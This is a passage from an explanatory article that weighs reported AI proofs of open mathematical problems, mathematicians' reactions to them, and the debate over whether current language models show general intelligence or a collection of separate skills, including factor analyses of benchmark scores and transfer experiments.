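The second result concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists proposed in 1999. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables meets every condition. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's model produced a method claimed to need fewer steps than this once n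 is large enough, however small δ is.

The result would not settle whether 3-SAT has a truly fast solution, which is the P versus NP question. OpenAI says the model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time limit than the one in the paper, but it is still enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

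Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They warned against treating their participation as certification. Anthropic also claims to have refuted the hypothesis. The latest report on the checking, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, states that researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs.

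The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Clay Institute's problem requires proving that the theory exists, meaning that it makes mathematical sense without approximations. It also requires proving that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part.

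The company at first withheld its 1,147-page proof and gave it to a committee of five physicists. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied that the Lean code proved existence, but that "we do not claim to fully understand" the long proof. The full proof was later released after criticism of the secrecy. The mass gap problem remains unsolved.

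Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, disputes that the model solved even half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description excludes "weak existence", where a proof shows that some limiting theory exists but does not establish enough of its properties. He says OpenAI proved weak existence. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description. Jaffe sat on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", but neither fact shows that the result meets the prize's conditions. The dispute is about which theorem the prize requires, so Lean cannot settle it.

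### What mathematicians say about the ideas

The most common verdict is that the models extended known methods. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told The Economist that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for proving the mass gap and guesses that a proof is far off. After a quick look at the released pages, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few new ideas.

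An earlier group of results drew similar reactions. In August, OpenAI said that its then-unreleased model Astra had solved ten major open problems (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). One problem was about two-player games in quantum theory. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) called the news a "wow" but had "a complicated mix of feelings" because he had spent a couple of years of graduate school on the same question. The AI proof starts where his earlier theorem stopped and gets past its limits.

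Another of the ten was a proof that some groups, which are abstract collections of symmetries, are not "sofic", meaning that finite collections cannot approximate them. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that people had already made progress on this question in two recent papers. OpenAI's mathematicians tried to credit these earlier ideas in their paper, he said, but the company's first press release did not mention them. Someone who read only the press release would have overestimated how much of the solution was new.

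Searches that relied heavily on AI set new records for the rank of elliptic curves in 2026, but every record used a technique that Noam Elkies had introduced in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how many independent families of fractions solve it. The highest known rank rose from at least 29 in 2024 to at least 32 in 2026. One participant estimated that he and others had examined about 10¹⁹ curves. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Blair Butler, one of the record-holders, thinks finding out would take a "genuine new idea".

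Other results are harder to describe as repeating familiar work. In December 2025, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry, whereas people would have used the usual methods. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covered his claim before peer review. Boden would call this result combination, and many human discoveries also consist of bringing a tool from one field into another.

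If the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis survives review, it will be the result that is hardest to reconcile with the claim. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis, so a system that favoured the most common opinion in its training text would have treated it as true. The system could also have learned from sceptics such as Williams, who felt vindicated by the news, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. But finding a method that refutes a hypothesis is much harder than doubting it.

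None of these accounts describes a new concept that changed how mathematicians think about a field, a change Boden would call transformation. It may be too early to expect one, because experts can't yet follow some of the proofs. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, but could help the field after serious rewriting.

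Terence Tao calls the work of understanding a finished proof "proof digestion". Until mathematicians have done this work, they may mistake an unfamiliar arrangement of old techniques for a new idea, or overlook a new idea in a long, badly written proof. If a proof is hard to understand, that is a reason to postpone judgement about its originality, but it is not evidence for or against the claim that AI systems only reproduce patterns from internet data.

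### Solving a problem and choosing one

Mathematicians had already picked out the most famous of these problems. The Clay Institute chose Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills because experts thought them important, and computer scientists had explained for decades what would follow if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false. Starting from a known problem helps a solver greatly, because a good question may take years to find and often suggests which methods are worth trying.

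Several mathematicians suspected that a model may have chosen some of the questions in the October manuscripts itself, Infobae reports. They told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the model could have generated thousands of questions and kept the ones it managed to answer, which would not show that it can recognise an important question.

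The number of failures matters for a similar reason. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results. If each family answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, so a list of hundreds of successes can come from a system that fails on most of what it tries. OpenAI also decided which problems to try and which results were significant enough to publish. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well.

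A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Retrieving those papers was useful, but a Lean certificate would not have revealed the mistake, because it only shows that a proof is correct.

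## Do current models have general intelligence or a collection of skills?

Current models fall somewhere between the two. Their scores on very different tests tend to rise together, as they would if the models had some general ability. But training in one field often helps only a little in another, and once trained, a model doesn't build up experience the way a person does. GPT-6 Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems, yet it often gets everyday questions about pictures wrong. Whether such a system counts as generally intelligent also depends on what "general" means, and researchers disagree about both the definition and the evidence.

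### What each view predicts

| | If models have general ability | If models have a collection of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one task | Helps with many others | Helps only with very similar tasks |
| Fields with little training data | Models are somewhat weaker | Models have large gaps |
| Scores on different tests | Rise together | Rise separately, unless developers train every skill at once |
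| New tasks | A few examples are enough | Models need a lot of practice |

Scores that rise together are weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem, because developers train many skills at once. A company that trains its model on mathematics, law and programming will raise all three scores even if nothing learned in one field carries over to the others. Experiments on transfer, and on learning from a few examples, better distinguish general intelligence from a collection of skills.

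People don't fit the middle column perfectly either. Psychologists have found for more than a century that practice at one task rarely helps much with a very different one, so a model could carry little skill from one field to another and still be as general as a person.

### The argument that models already qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence. They informally define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, with both breadth across fields and depth within them. Their definition does not require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, or a humanlike way of working.

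They reject the idea of a single decisive test. According to Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, they look for evidence at three levels:

- At the Turing-test level, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
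- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels, and point out that very few people reach the third. In a 2025 Turing test at their university, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans.

To the objection that models are stochastic parrots and must therefore fail on truly new problems, Chen and colleagues reply that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems and that training on code improves their reasoning in other fields. The first point is stronger now, because models have since solved problems that had been open for decades. Experiments on whether training in one field improves reasoning in others have had mixed results.

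They answer the objection that models have no body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the objection that models lack a world model by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This standard is easy to meet, and a system can meet it in text but still misjudge from a picture whether a box will tip off a table.

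Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues' response to this objection matters most to the dispute. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The two sides could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether models have general intelligence.

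### Objections from philosophers and scientists

The philosopher Tim Maudlin commented on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy website Daily Nous. He wrote that a look-up table with a stored answer to every possible question could in principle pass any test conducted by keyboard, though nobody would call the table intelligent. He argued that when we infer that another person is intelligent, we also rely on knowing that they have a human brain, and that knowing how engineers built a computer is just as relevant.

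Maudlin is right that behaviour alone can't settle the question. So the inner workings of models matter more, and researchers have found both general procedures and stored patterns in them. No real model could be a complete look-up table, because the table would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but says it is irrelevant, since his look-up table example shows only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence.

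Daniel Story found it inconsistent that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but call it an anthropocentric bias to count tasks that involve movement. Story wrote that an alien talking to us by radio might be intelligent without being able to do what people do. Will Conner objected that Stephen Hawking had a body, and that people usually require one because an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. A model that runs a program and reads the error message gets feedback of a kind, so this objection applies better to a simple chatbot than to a coding agent.

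In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat both people and models as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but he says that a language model's known mechanism, statistical optimisation of token prediction, explains its behaviour, so there is no need to assume intelligence.

However, this describes how training changes the weights and explains little about what the trained network does. Researchers have completely explained how one small network performs addition on a set of dials, but that doesn't mean the network cannot add. A full account of a large model might likewise describe how it reasons. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

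The critic Eryk Salvaggio makes a different objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He says that engineers design language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat such text as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to distrust the Turing test, but a weaker objection to tests that use an unpublished game or an open mathematical problem, because developers could not have trained the model on the answer. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

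Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature*. A longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that claims like this confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. If they are right, models should do much worse where developers have given them less practice.

### Uneven ability and practice task by task

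Two OpenAI founders who have since left the company argued that models have a collection of separate skills, in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025. Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two competitive programming students, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first.

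Andrej Karpathy said that when he used AI to help write a program unlike most code on the internet, the models kept misunderstanding it and trying to make it more conventional. He also complained that models don't remember what users teach them, and he expected AGI to take about another decade.

Developers' spending fits this picture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that they are investing heavily in specialised training material, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. An environment for bookkeeping might contain a copy of an accounting program, some invoices and an automatic check of the finished accounts. If practice at bookkeeping also taught a model to handle insurance claims, developers would have less reason to pay for environments for both. But they might still do so, since even a small improvement can be valuable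 in a field with many customers.

Some of these criticisms hold up better now than others. Models' abilities are still very uneven, which is often called "jagged intelligence", the title of Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review. Karpathy's experience with coding is probably less typical now, since the time horizons METR measures have grown so much since then. Sutskever's comparison no longer fits every test, because Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than a typical person, though it may have practiced a lot on similar games first.

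Models' uneven abilities are also hard to interpret, because people's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be unable to cook. Models seem strange because they fail at things almost everyone can do, such as judging whether a car will fit into a space. People practice judging sizes for years, so models could be failing because they have too little training data on it, as the skills view predicts. But OpenAI's best score on Guo and colleagues' physical and spatial questions doubled from one model to the next. Either the company trained its model on such questions or a general improvement helped with them, and we can't tell which from the score.

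### One factor behind many scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single factor, which he called general intelligence. Researchers can look for a similar factor in language models by analyzing the models' scores on a set of tests in the same way.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) examined how models' scores on different tests correlate, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The study started with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates, and analysed 591 of them on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history and common sense. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, where 0 means no relationship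 and 1 is a perfect match. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

These correlations between three of their tests illustrate where such a percentage comes from. In Winogrande, a model must work out what a word or gap in an ambiguous sentence refers to.

| | School mathematics | European history | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
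| European history | 0.68 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Winogrande | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1 |

First, rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. Then add up each model's three scores and divide by √3, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The variance of this combined score is

(3 + 2 × (0.68 + 0.69 + 0.86)) / 3 = 2.49

The combined score accounts for 83% of the total variation in the three tests. If the tests had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only a third. Principal component analysis finds the weights that make this share as large as possible, and here equal weights are very nearly the best. Ilić and Gignac used a related method that separates general variation from variation specific to one test or a few similar ones.

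Other researchers have found the same pattern, though the share depends on the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten. Epoch AI found only about half on a more varied set that included videos, computer games and office work. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the same method to combine many scores into a few, then used those to predict how models would do on other tasks.

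A few studies found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Some of the models that scored highest on language modelling were mediocre at reasoning. Epoch AI found a weak second factor, on which models scored high if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and put less emphasis on mathematics, at which its models were not exceptional. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for separate skills.

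### How training scale could produce the same factor

Suppose developers train eight models, four on a small budget and four on a large one. Each model learns mathematics and history from completely separate material, so neither subject helps with the other.

| Budget | Mathematics and history scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| Small | 20 and 20, 20 and 30, 30 and 20, 30 and 30 |
| Large | 70 and 70, 70 and 80, 80 and 70, 80 and 80 |

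Among the four models with the same budget, a good mathematics score does not predict a good history score. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, and one factor, the size of the budget, accounts for 98% of the variation. Epoch AI makes the same point about real models by describing two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the scores, while in the "contingent" world, developers pay for each improvement separately but improve everything at once.

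The general factor in real models partly reflects size and date. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of weights. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the factors found by Ilić and Gignac and by Ruan and colleagues are largely stand-ins for size. When Kearns treated size as a separate influence on a model's abilities, the dominant factor disappeared.

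Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the number of weights accounts for only about 29% of the variation in general scores, if the relationship is linear. Scale also includes the amount of training text, and a small model may have trained on more text than a large one.

Krakauer tested the effect of time by removing the general upward trend from each test's scores. The first factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so models that are unusually good for their release date on one test still tend to be good for their date on the others. This rules out the simplest explanation, that newer models are better at everything, but budgets could still explain the pattern, since companies with more money could release better models than their rivals release at the same time.

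Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four tests, the factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. But the later group had only four models, so one unusual model could produce the change. He also reports that scores on five tests had an average correlation of −0.24 after he removed the first factor, which he takes as evidence of hidden specialisation. But removing the factor would produce an average correlation of around −0.25 anyway, because the factor gave the five tests nearly equal weight, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero.

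Even if a factor remained after all these corrections, it might not be a single ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. A model with thousands of narrow skills, many of them useful on several tests, would produce the same pattern.

The influence of scale is also weaker evidence for the skills view than it first appears. If developers make a model larger and train it on more general text, and it improves at tasks they never aimed at, then scale has produced a general improvement. Only transfer experiments can distinguish this from the effects of training on each task separately.

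### Does training in one field help in another?

Researchers have trained models in one field and tested them in others, with mixed results. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games alone improved scores by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on tasks labelled "cognition". The models were still bad at the games, so the gains probably didn't come from skill at playing them. The paper suggests that the models had learned to satisfy several conditions at once. They may also have learned something simpler, such as how to give an answer in the required form.

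*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other fields. They improved little at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables unless they practised those tasks directly. The paper's explanation is that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, programming and science in pretraining, and practice of any kind helped them use that knowledge. In mathematics and programming, training in other fields helped more with easy problems than with competition problems.

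This result supports both sides. Transfer did occur, but it was smallest in the fields with the least pretraining data, where the skills view predicts gaps. The result also fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has.

Two other experiments trained models only on mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked examples. Fine-tuning made models worse at some skills outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its gains outside mathematics were limited. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that two models with 3 and 4 billion weights scored about the same or slightly better on general reasoning and programming after the training. The paper calls this effective transfer, but a steady score shows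 only that the training did not make the model worse.

All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones and measured transfer only in the last stage of training. Transfer might be much greater during pretraining, because that is when a model learns the language and general knowledge that every later task depends on.

### Learning after training ends

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still learn from text in its prompt, such as a few solved examples. In 2024, Google tested this with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, translated between Kalamang and English about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

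The model could not have learned this from pretraining, so it is a good example of learning a new task from little material. Other researchers later found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations. The models they tested had therefore learned mainly by matching examples, as people sometimes do when learning a language, but they made poor use of rules that would have helped a linguist.

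A model keeps what it learns this way only while the text remains in its context. Software can save notes and show them to the model again later, and Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much this can help. But a person who spends a year in a job also gets faster, develops habits and notices things without looking them up. A model with fixed weights has to reread its notes and can use only what it or someone else wrote down, so this part of Karpathy's criticism still applies.

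*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a leading theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten equally weighted abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

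The total depends on the decision to weight the ten abilities equally, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The profile is more useful than the total because it shows that a model can match an educated adult in some abilities and have almost none of another, which would be very rare in a healthy person. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, for example by giving a model without long-term memory a huge amount of text to read each time.

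### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, reject the comparison with people altogether. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution prepared people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and people rarely notice what they cannot do. Bats, for example, can find their way by echoes far better than people can. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but they call him bad at chess by the standard of ordinary computer programs, which beat him easily.

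Some researchers conclude that most definitions of AGI contradict themselves, since these definitions use the word "general" for the limited range of things people do. They suggest aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to perform better than general ones, because a system that spends its limited resources on protein structures should predict them better than one that must also fold laundry.

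Carlsen's example shows that people's abilities are low in some fields, which is different from being narrow. A person who plays chess, cooks, raises children and learns a language is a generalist even if a machine could do each of these things better. The proposed measure is also incomplete because speed of learning depends on how much similar practice a system has already had. Chollet's definition tries to account for this prior practice.

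Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had objected to this view of human intelligence in December 2025. He said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any calculation a real computer can. Hassabis argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable.

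Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern to find, like predicting the next toss of a fair coin, so being unable to learn them isn't evidence that a learner is narrow.

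Hassabis's comparison also has a weakness, because any laptop with enough memory is general in Turing's sense: it can run any program that somebody writes for it. Unlike laptops, people can learn a task without anyone writing the program, with limited time and few examples. So even on Hassabis's view, a test of general intelligence would have to measure something close to the speed of learning that Goldfeder and colleagues propose.
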